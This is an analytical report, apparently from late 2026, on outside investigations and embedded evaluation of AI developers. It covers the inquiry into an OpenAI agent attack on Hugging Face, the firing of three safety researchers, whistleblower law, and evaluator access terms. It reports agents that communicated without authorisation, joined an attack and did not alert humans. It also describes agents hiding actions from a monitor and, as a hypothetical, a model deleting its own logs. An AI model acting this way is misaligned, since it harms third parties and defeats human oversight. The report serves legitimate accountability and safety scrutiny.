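This admission is significant because it concerns the investigators' own choices. OpenAI did not have to threaten anyone or refuse permission to publish. The report's tone is probably somewhat gentler than it would have been if the team had not needed another invitation. The findings still deserve weight, since the central ones are difficult to soften. The investigators reported that about 1,200 agents had communicated without authorisation, that about 700 had joined the attack, and that none of those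 whose transcripts they searched had tried to alert a human.

The agreement on scope probably protected OpenAI more than the editing did. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) highlighted OpenAI's disclosure that it took about a week to learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also disclosed that an internal team had noticed some of the agents' unauthorised activity in late May. Why nobody acted sooner is among the most important questions about the incident, and among the most embarrassing for the company. The investigators' job did not include answering that question, so OpenAI did not need to edit their report to keep an answer out.

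### Too restrictive, or a good precedent?

Several members of Congress thought the public had learned too little. Representative Greg Casar told OpenAI that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access" was no substitute for releasing information publicly. According to CyberScoop, Senator Josh Hawley complained that the investigators had a limited view of what led to the attack and what followed it. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. That does not answer the objection that outsiders could not check OpenAI's account of what happened before and after the attack.

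Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had denied the investigators any information they requested. The published timeline provides part of the answer. OpenAI did not supply the broader data that the investigators proposed on August 3, but later agreed to most, though not all, of a revised proposal. The investigators considered the resulting transcripts close to complete for the period they were studying, so by then the dates and the list of questions limited the investigation more than missing transcripts did.

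Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, went further and told Nolan that OpenAI's terms had made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared it to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage, with only days to read thousands of pages of logs. The comparison is fair about the lack of time but overstates the loss of evidence, because OpenAI says it encrypted and quarantined the model instead of deleting it. A later investigation could still examine the model if OpenAI agreed or a court or regulator required it.

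David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, objected to the relationship itself. He wanted the investigation done by dozens of people who had no access to protect and could take as long as they needed. The podcaster Nathan Labenz, who had helped test GPT-4, made a similar criticism in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights* (2026). The investigators' own footnote supports both criticisms. But people with no connection to AI companies would also need the skill to analyse such an incident, and few organisations have it.

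Labenz's co-host, Prakash Narayanan, defended the limits. He argued that investigations need deadlines, that deadlines require a restricted scope, and that lawyers take over such decisions once a company faces a possible criminal case and questions from Congress. This may well explain what OpenAI did, though OpenAI has not given it as a reason. It is less convincing as a justification, because a company's legal risk is likely to be greatest where its own decisions contributed to the harm, and lawyers who set the scope will therefore tend to exclude the questions that matter most to the public. Labenz replied that executives should sometimes accept legal risk instead of treating their lawyers' advice as binding.

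The investigators judged the arrangement much more favourably. They thanked OpenAI's staff for answering questions during a busy period, praised the company for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and called the exercise an "excellent precedent" for outside investigations. Their praise is weaker evidence than the timeline, because they had just acknowledged a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. On August 3, they had offered to finish using the data they had. OpenAI could have accepted a report full of warnings about missing evidence, but it helped to measure how much was missing, collected more than a thousand transcripts and invited them back, even though fuller data were likely to make the incident look worse.

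That is good evidence that OpenAI wanted the investigators to understand what the agents had done. But the published terms did not oblige OpenAI to extend the work. If it had stopped after the planned two days, the public would have received a report based on roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and the investigators would not yet have known how much they were missing.

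## What happens to people who speak across the boundary?

Evaluators rely on people who volunteer facts, as some of OpenAI's researchers did during the Hugging Face investigation. A company that thinks these people said too much can end their access or employment.

### A GPT-4 tester's warning

Nathan Labenz, a podcaster who helped test GPT-4, says OpenAI removed him from its testing programme in 2022 after he raised concerns about the model. He told the story in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive.

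Labenz first got access to the model as a customer, then joined a group of outsiders who looked for dangerous behaviour. By his account, the version he tested would help with almost any request, however harmful, and he thought the testing was too weak for such a capable model. He consulted friends who worked on AI safety, then took his concerns to a member of OpenAI's board, who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had not used it. Labenz says the board member later reported hearing that Labenz had been indiscreet, and OpenAI ended his part in the programme.

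This account comes only from Labenz. He later acknowledged that OpenAI was doing more safety work than he could see at the time, and the company spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023.

It is also unclear which conversation led to Labenz losing his place. A company can reasonably object to a tester discussing an unreleased model with friends, but it has much less reason to object to a tester speaking to a board member, because the board's job is to oversee the company. Labenz did both, so other testers could not tell from his case whether it was safe to approach the board.

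### The exit agreements of 2024

OpenAI also restricted what employees could say after they left. In May 2024, Vox revealed that departing employees had to sign a strict promise not to disparage the company or risk losing their vested equity (shares they had already earned). For some, it was worth far more than their salaries. On May 18, Altman wrote that he was "embarrassed" by the provision and that OpenAI would change it, according to TechRepublic's *Some Generative AI Company Employees Pen Letter Wanting ‘Right to Warn’*. An internal memo seen by CNBC that month showed OpenAI had ended the practice.

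Promises like the one METR's founder made can rule out even criticism based on public information. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, said he gave up his equity to remain free to criticise the company, as Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported.

OpenAI's reversal removed one penalty but left others. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee, noted that the contracts people signed on joining had historically put their vested equity at risk if the company fired them for "cause", which included breaching confidentiality. He wrote on X that employees might still fear being fired and sued for damages, according to InformationWeek's *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections*.

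In June 2024, Hilton, Kokotajlo and 11 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to tolerate open criticism and to create an anonymous way to report risks to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee that included members of its board, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' open letter calls for whistleblower protections* (2024). Both were part of the company, so neither met the request for an independent recipient.

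In July, whistleblowers said they had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, that OpenAI's severance and non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) covers the complaint and a related letter from Senator Chuck Grassley. In the Office of Senator Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI*, a group of senators pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict non-retaliation policies and whistleblower channels, and asked whether OpenAI followed these practices itself.

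In another 2024 case, which closely resembles the later dismissals, OpenAI fired safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a safety and security memo he had shared with outside researchers for comment, after removing a sensitive detail. By his account, OpenAI also objected to his conversations with outsiders about AI policy. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, several dozen former colleagues confirmed that such conversations were normal at the company.

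### Three dismissals in 2026

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on the incident. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

Korbak, Balesni and Wang had all argued publicly for more caution. Korbak and Balesni had led an influential 2025 paper on the value of monitoring a model's chain of thought, which Wang co-authored. Wang also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up.

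Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* carries the Journal's later account of the dismissals. In the summer of 2026, some people at AI companies were discussing new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of their steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs, and Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also shared a version with Greenblatt, after removing company secrets and getting OpenAI's permission to talk to him about it.

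On September 1, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. To find the source, OpenAI's security staff questioned several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the staff named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. They found that some of the researchers had set these messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same time and fired them.

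Korbak, who had worked with Greenblatt on the Hugging Face investigation, says the two communicated through OpenAI's messaging system and Signal. Greenblatt denies giving The Information any confidential information. The three researchers also deny being the outlet's source, and say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

The researchers published their accounts of the dismissals on October 8. The Indian Express (2026) and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* quote them at length. The table compares these accounts, and details the researchers gave the Journal, with what OpenAI has said about each point.

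| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's public reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR in the wrong way and used unsanctioned channels. | Talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models. | It had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason for the firings. |
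| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets. | He never shared company secrets. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. | The same as for Korbak. |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email. | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting. She had asked it to remove the access nearly a year earlier. She opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once. | It had no problem with the access itself. |

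On October 9, OpenAI's research leaders defended the decision, writing that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described. They said the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns, and that OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces the statement. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

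### What neither side has shown

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it, or which policy they broke. The researchers say they never received a written explanation. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. That architecture could be a legitimate trade secret, but this does not establish whether anyone leaked it.

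Korbak called the disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, which is a fair defence if the worry is hackers getting into a phone. But they also prevent an employer from checking what its staff told an outsider, and neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use the deleted messages to show whether there was a leak. METR may know what Korbak told its staff, but it declined to comment on the dismissals.

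The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI fired the three researchers for their criticism. The researchers wrote that nearly 400 OpenAI employees had signed a petition in July for an industry-wide slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. So signing it cannot explain why OpenAI chose these three. Korbak had also written on X that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy to be allowed to say so. But OpenAI fired three prominent critics at once, and two of them say the reasons it gave them concerned contact with outside safety groups.

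OpenAI's denial does not fully address this point. A company could welcome criticism from its staff and still punish them for how they talk to an evaluator. Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him for this. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to communication with METR. This conflicts with Korbak's account, unless OpenAI was referring to his use of Signal rather than what he told METR.

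Critics have drawn firmer conclusions. Three people who support whistleblowers wrote in Fortune that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) notes that the dismissals came less than three weeks after Altman had called employee-like access for evaluators "a great idea". The timing looks bad for OpenAI, but a company can give evaluators access under a contract and still forbid its staff to pass them secrets privately, without contradicting itself. It is disputed whether the three dismissed employees did that.

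On October 29, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three fired researchers had shared, with whom, and why this was a reason to fire them. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by November 13, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. A specific answer would help outsiders judge the case, especially if the researchers agreed to let OpenAI discuss it.

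### What the researchers asked for

In their open letter to OpenAI's safety committees and board members, the three made recommendations about the company's future conduct and did not ask for their jobs back. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators and not to use the dismissals as a pretext for abandoning it. They also asked it to preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models and to support open discussion between its safety researchers and those elsewhere.

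In the letter, the researchers also urged OpenAI to explain how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are", as thezvi quotes it. They said their work had fallen within the norms of the time. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing procedures for the Hugging Face investigation as the work went on, and Korbak believed he was following its policies and norms. If that is right, he may have had no settled rule to consult.

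A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. OpenAI's later actions are better evidence of its position than this statement, because it had already publicly committed to embedded evaluators and was unlikely to announce that it opposed open discussion. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but on November 16 it signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators. All three researchers still criticised the new arrangements as a retreat from Altman's earlier promise, and thezvi agreed with them.

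### How an unclear rule silences permitted speech

The researchers warned that their dismissals would have a chilling effect, meaning that fear of punishment would stop people from saying things they are allowed to say. Discouraging leaks of trade secrets does not count, because the company is entitled to forbid them. The harm is that evaluators no longer hear answers that people are allowed to give.

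Suppose an evaluator asks an engineer whether a model has ever deleted its own logs. The engineer thinks the rules probably allow her to answer, but sees a 5% chance that the company would treat the answer as a breach and fire her. She considers losing her job 50 times as bad as leaving the question unanswered. Answering is then worthwhile only if the chance of being fired is below 2%, so she says she doesn't know.

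If her estimate is accurate, then out of 100 such questions she will withhold about 95 answers that the rules allow in order to avoid giving about five that they don't. A clear rule would let her give the 95 and refuse only the five, so the evaluator would learn much more and the company's secrets would be just as safe.

A smaller penalty would also help. If the engineer expected a mild reprimand only twice as bad as staying silent, she would answer whenever the risk was below 50%. OpenAI's leaders wrote that they would continue to be extremely forgiving of mistakes made in good faith. That promise could reassure staff only if they believe it, and an employee who accepts Wang's account will think OpenAI has just fired someone over an honest mistake.

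Small risks also add up. An employee who answers 20 questions, each with a 1% chance of leading to dismissal, has about an 18% chance of being dismissed. The people who know most about a problem are likely to get the most questions, so they have the most reason to be careful.

Unexplained dismissals make the uncertainty worse. If OpenAI had said it fired the three only for using Signal, their colleagues could have stopped using Signal and kept talking to METR. Without knowing the specific reason, a cautious employee may avoid Signal, Greenblatt, METR and open criticism of the company. OpenAI has a fair reason to protect its former employees' privacy, but it could publish a rule on contact with evaluators without discussing anyone's case. Anthropic gave its staff a more definite rule in October when it told them to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architecture.

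So far, there is little evidence that the dismissals silenced anyone. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues said they were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Wang worried that staff would be too afraid to tell evaluators what was really going on, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both know people at the company, but they are parties to the dispute and their sources are anonymous. OpenAI says its staff debate safety every day, but it has an equally strong interest in being believed. thezvi noted that no current employees had commented, which could mean that they are afraid, trust the company, or do not discuss personnel matters in public.

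Some OpenAI staff appear to have feared the consequences of speaking even before the 2026 dismissals. Every then-current OpenAI employee who signed the 2024 letter did so anonymously. A survey that found fear among OpenAI's staff now would therefore not by itself show that the dismissals caused it.

Comparing behaviour before and after October 2026 would give better evidence. Evaluators could count how often employees decline to answer and how often they volunteer information. They could also check interviews against documents. If an employee who wrote a report on deleted logs later says she knows nothing about them, she is probably afraid or following instructions. A fall in volunteered information at OpenAI, with no similar fall at Anthropic, would suggest something at OpenAI had changed. The effects of the dismissals and the November agreements would still be hard to separate, since new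 contracts may also limit who talks to evaluators.

An outside body could ask staff anonymously whether they had recently withheld something they believed they were allowed to share. This would measure the chilling effect more directly than asking whether they felt afraid.

### What the law protects

US whistleblower law mostly protects reports made to the government or within the company. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote on X that California law does not stop an employer from firing someone for disclosing information to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law that protected disclosures to an outside AI safety organisation, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He wrote this before the details of the OpenAI case had emerged, and declined to judge whether the dismissals were right.

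California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives additional protection to employees of frontier AI developers whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. They must reasonably believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

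A developer may not retaliate against these employees or use a contract to stop them from making such reports. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The next table applies these rules to an invented case in which a model deletes its own logs and the person reporting it reasonably believes this poses a catastrophic risk.

| Who reports the deletions | To whom | Does SB 53 protect the person from the developer? |
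|---|---|---|
| A safety researcher at the developer | The attorney general or a manager | Yes |
| A safety researcher at the developer | An external evaluator | No |
| An engineer at the developer with no safety duties | The attorney general | No, though California's general whistleblower law may apply if the deletions break a law |
| An evaluator's employee | The attorney general | No, because the person does not work for the developer |

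The legal position of the three dismissed researchers depends on facts that OpenAI has not disclosed. If OpenAI fired Korbak for the way he talked to METR, SB 53 probably does not protect him. If it fired him for telling his managers that its models were becoming impossible to monitor, the act might protect him, provided he reasonably believed the danger was serious enough. The same applies to Balesni's conversations with a board member and an executive.

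Both motives could also have played a part. Under SB 53, an employee who sues must first show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. A court case could therefore force OpenAI to produce evidence that it has kept private.

Federal protection is patchier. An SEC rule forbids using a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from reporting a possible violation of securities law to the agency. It could protect an evaluator's employee who reports that a developer lied to investors about a model's safety, but not one who reports a dangerous model that the developer has described honestly. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover reports of serious dangers from AI even if no law had been broken. As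 introduced, it would protect independent contractors as well as employees, but only for reports to the government, to Congress or within the company.

None of these rules would have restored Labenz's place in the GPT-4 testing programme. Whistleblower laws mainly protect people's jobs, and a volunteer tester doesn't have a job at the company. An evaluator that reports a developer to a regulator also has little protection against losing its access.

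Bullock's doubt about protecting disclosures to private groups is generally reasonable, since anyone can found a safety organisation, and it might have ties to a competitor. The doubt is weaker when the company has invited the evaluator in, agreed on the subjects it may examine and bound it to secrecy. An employee who answers that evaluator's questions on those subjects reveals little that the company had not already agreed to share. But current law gives even this employee no specific protection if the company later decides that the answer revealed too much.

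## Who controls publication when evaluators work inside the company?

OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let outsiders see much more of their work less than three weeks before OpenAI dismissed its three safety researchers. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He wanted evaluators to work inside the leading companies and named METR as a suitable choice, according to ETV Bharat. He also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day to give evaluators employee-like access, as thezvi recounts, and days later OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence".

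A company can promise an evaluator access without promising it editorial independence, and vice versa. An evaluator could be allowed to read every company document and still need permission to publish, or it could be free to publish but have been shown very little.

Later in September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that listed independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. The accord did not specify how evaluations should work, so evaluators had to negotiate terms with each company.

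### What the companies asked for in private

In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. On October 5, two people familiar with the talks said, both companies were still asking for strict editorial control. By October 8, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

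Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said it had told past evaluators that they controlled their methods, conclusions and choice of what to publish. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they learned how its models operate and the two sides got used to working together. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

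Both companies described their current position, so their replies do not rule out that they had asked for more on October 5. Reuters did not name its sources, who may have had a stake in the talks.

OpenAI's account of its standard practice also omits some recent exceptions. In June, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring system. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

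### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters describes three tiers that Anthropic is developing, with METR in the highest.

Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can challenge the redactions in public. Reuters named no evaluator in this tier. The third tier adds employee-level access, with similar publication rights. Anthropic is also working with Faculty. It said all its partnerships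 except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's safety practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. If it removed a passage about how training had taught a model to delete its logs, METR could write that Anthropic had removed evidence about the cause of a fault and that METR considered this unjustified. Readers would not learn the cause, but journalists, investors and legislators would know what to ask about. METR's right to object also makes the redactions it does not challenge more credible. Anthropic still makes the final decision on redactions, so METR's objection works only if the company minds the publicity.

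First-tier evaluators are in a weaker position. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the current review, so SecureBio has a reason to please the company while writing that review. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone tells them so.

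A trial period is reasonable for an evaluator that has never handled a company's secrets, and a careless sentence about biological weapons could do great harm. But a right to redact dangerous details would address that risk without giving Anthropic control over the rest of the report. Anthropic also had some evidence of SecureBio's discretion, because SecureBio had already published a pilot review of the company's previous risk report. Anthropic has kept Amodei's promise of publication "without editorial control" for METR, but not yet for SecureBio.

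### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has its own task and timetable. OpenAI said the evaluators could publish their findings after it had redacted confidential information.

| Evaluator | Length or extent | Main question | What the public will get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Two reports, from which OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
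| METR | One training run at first; a second assessment awaits agreement on its scope | Did the run produce bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed? | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December; about eight more planned for early 2027 | How good are OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour? | One report, after redaction, with no results about internal-only models |
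| Goodfire | Analysis of models during training runs | What is happening inside a model as it learns? | Lessons from work done mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo will examine four claims about "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine the rules and controls that apply to it or its successors. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo plans one report on the first claim and another on the other three. Each will list the questions Apollo could not assess.

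For this work, OpenAI will provide relevant code, training data and reinforcement learning records, including the models' reasoning and rewards. Apollo can also question versions of a model saved partway through training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or a threat to its intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable.

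OpenAI can therefore keep a sensitive fact out of Apollo's report by redacting it from a draft or by withholding the underlying record from the start. If OpenAI redacts the fact, Apollo knows what is missing and can tell readers how much it matters. When the record itself is withheld, Apollo may know only that OpenAI refused a request, and cannot tell whether the record would have changed its conclusions.

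METR has more freedom but a smaller subject. It will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, using saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour in training and tests, and reports from OpenAI's monitoring systems. METR can decide what to look for and how, within that run and the access OpenAI has agreed to. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed. The largest run is a sensible place to start, since new problems may well appear there first. But METR will not be able to tell whether a fault it finds is specific to that run or common across OpenAI's models.

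Transluce has published the most detailed terms. Its staff can use a handful of models and read their chains of thought, OpenAI's internal tests, many transcripts and the safety arguments that rest on them. They can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. OpenAI must also approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is hard to avoid when outsiders will handle trade secrets, but a company could also use it to turn away a critic, and the evaluator might find that hard to prove.

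In early 2027, Transluce and OpenAI intend to extend the work to cover how test results influence decisions to release a model. This is closer to what the public needs to know, because a good test does little if the company releases the model regardless of the results.

Goodfire's agreement is the least like an independent assessment. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to correct faults in their models, and thezvi wrote that the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. The same post cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's analysis could make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should give its conclusions less weight as outside assurance.

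### Delays and disputes

OpenAI can also ask evaluators to postpone publication under its rules on "responsible disclosure periods". *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) says these periods are meant to give a company time to fix problems before the public hears about them. Such a delay can be necessary. When METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system, they found a way for AI agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, and publishing it at once could have helped someone use it. The public summary appeared on October 22, ten weeks after the testing ended. OpenAI said it had by then repaired all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

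The case for delay is weaker when nobody can exploit the finding. If a model already on the market deletes its logs, customers can protect themselves by keeping a separate copy, but only once they know about the problem. Any delay needs a fixed end date, because a company that can keep extending it has something close to a veto over publication.

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first goes to its contact at the company. It can then appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It may also take concerns directly to the committee. Nathan Labenz lost his place as a GPT-4 tester after speaking to a board member, so a written right to approach a board committee is an improvement. But this right does not guarantee that the committee will side with Transluce, or that the public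 will hear about the dispute before the final report.

### Results about internal-only models

Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses internally but has not released. Its agreement prevents it from publishing results about such models, so its public report will cover only released ones. Transluce will give the committee its complete, unredacted findings.

If an internal-only model deleted log entries in 4 of 50 test runs, the committee would therefore find out, but the public would not. The committee might be able to do more about it than the public could, since OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, and outsiders who do not know that it received a warning cannot tell whether it took the warning seriously.

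Outsiders can already test released models, so the restriction keeps the public from learning much of what embedded evaluators are there to see. Models can also be dangerous before release. An internal model ran most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and a rule like Transluce's would have barred the outside investigators from publishing their findings about it.

OpenAI has some reason to keep an unreleased model's abilities secret from its rivals, but it could have reserved the right to redact particular results instead of excluding them all.

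### What evaluators can say about their own limits

Meta-transparency, or disclosing the conditions of an evaluation, makes up for some of these restrictions. Apollo considers the right to describe its working conditions an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. Transluce will publish its requests and whether OpenAI approved or declined each one, and will explain how those decisions affected its conclusions. METR said its report on Anthropic would describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work, Reuters reported.

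These rights discourage unreasonable refusals. If a company knows that an evaluator will publish the words "we asked for the records of internal incidents and the company declined", it may find it less embarrassing to hand over the records. The rights also help other evaluators, who can see what a company has agreed to before and ask for the same.

Readers can infer more about a hidden result when the company chose to hide that particular result. Transluce must leave out every result about an internal-only model, good or bad, so a reader who thought that 20% of such models had a serious fault should still think so after learning of the restriction. But if a company would redact 90% of bad results and 30% of good ones, learning that it had redacted a result should raise the reader's estimate for that model from 20% to about 43%. A company that wants to avoid such inferences has a reason to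 prefer a blanket ban.

Meta-transparency cannot replace the missing evidence. When an evaluator says a redaction weakened its report, readers have to trust its judgement of how much, so Cotra's objection to relying on opaque judgement applies here too. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) similarly says that others may struggle to check Apollo's conclusions if OpenAI limits the supporting evidence. The right to complain also doesn't oblige a company to change anything. An evaluator could truthfully report that it had seen almost nothing, and the company could still advertise that it had let an evaluator in.

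### Do OpenAI's terms meet Altman's pledge?

The evaluators do not have employee-like access, and two of them have made this fairly clear. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. According to TecnoAndroid, Apollo says that a truly independent evaluation would need such access, including to records that a developer might prefer to hide. These statements are more credible because both organisations have an interest in staying on good terms with OpenAI.

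In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the evaluators' tasks were very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff message each other. Evaluators may find problems on Slack that they would not have known to ask about. At Anthropic, METR drew on informal Slack polls of employees for its November report.

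The three researchers OpenAI had dismissed also objected. Tomek Korbak wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to retreat from quietly. Mikita Balesni recalled that in his last week at the company he watched outside evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why these talks were necessary when Altman had promised employee-like access, and said nobody had a good answer. According to thezvi, Jasmine Wang also saw the agreements as a retreat, and all three thought the structure would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. They have a dispute with OpenAI, but readers can check their main point against the published terms.

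Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI had given each evaluator different terms and could approve the members of many of the teams. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Different tasks require different access, since Goodfire needs to see a model's internal workings and Transluce needs to see OpenAI's tests. It is less clear why an evaluator's task should determine whether it can publish results about an internal-only model.

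thezvi also pointed out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had asked to examine internal incidents. In the week of the announcement, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. Apollo's study of internal use may touch on some of these, but reviewing them is nobody's main task. At Anthropic, METR can publish findings about both incidents and safety practices.

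OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved-contact list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside evaluators, said the evaluators would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

The lack of standards explains why the terms differ, but not why they fall short of the pledge. OpenAI knows what access its own employees have, and Anthropic had given METR roughly that level of access a month earlier. A better defence is that OpenAI has admitted four organisations with different skills, and giving them all broad access to its systems would increase the risk of leaks. Several narrow studies might also find problems that one broad study would miss. Even thezvi welcomed the agreements,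 on the grounds that the work was useful, the partners were credible and nobody had forced OpenAI to take part. But Altman had promised employee-like access, and OpenAI did not mention his pledge when it announced the agreements. It presented them as part of its commitments under the White House accord, which set no level of access.

### What evaluators have published so far

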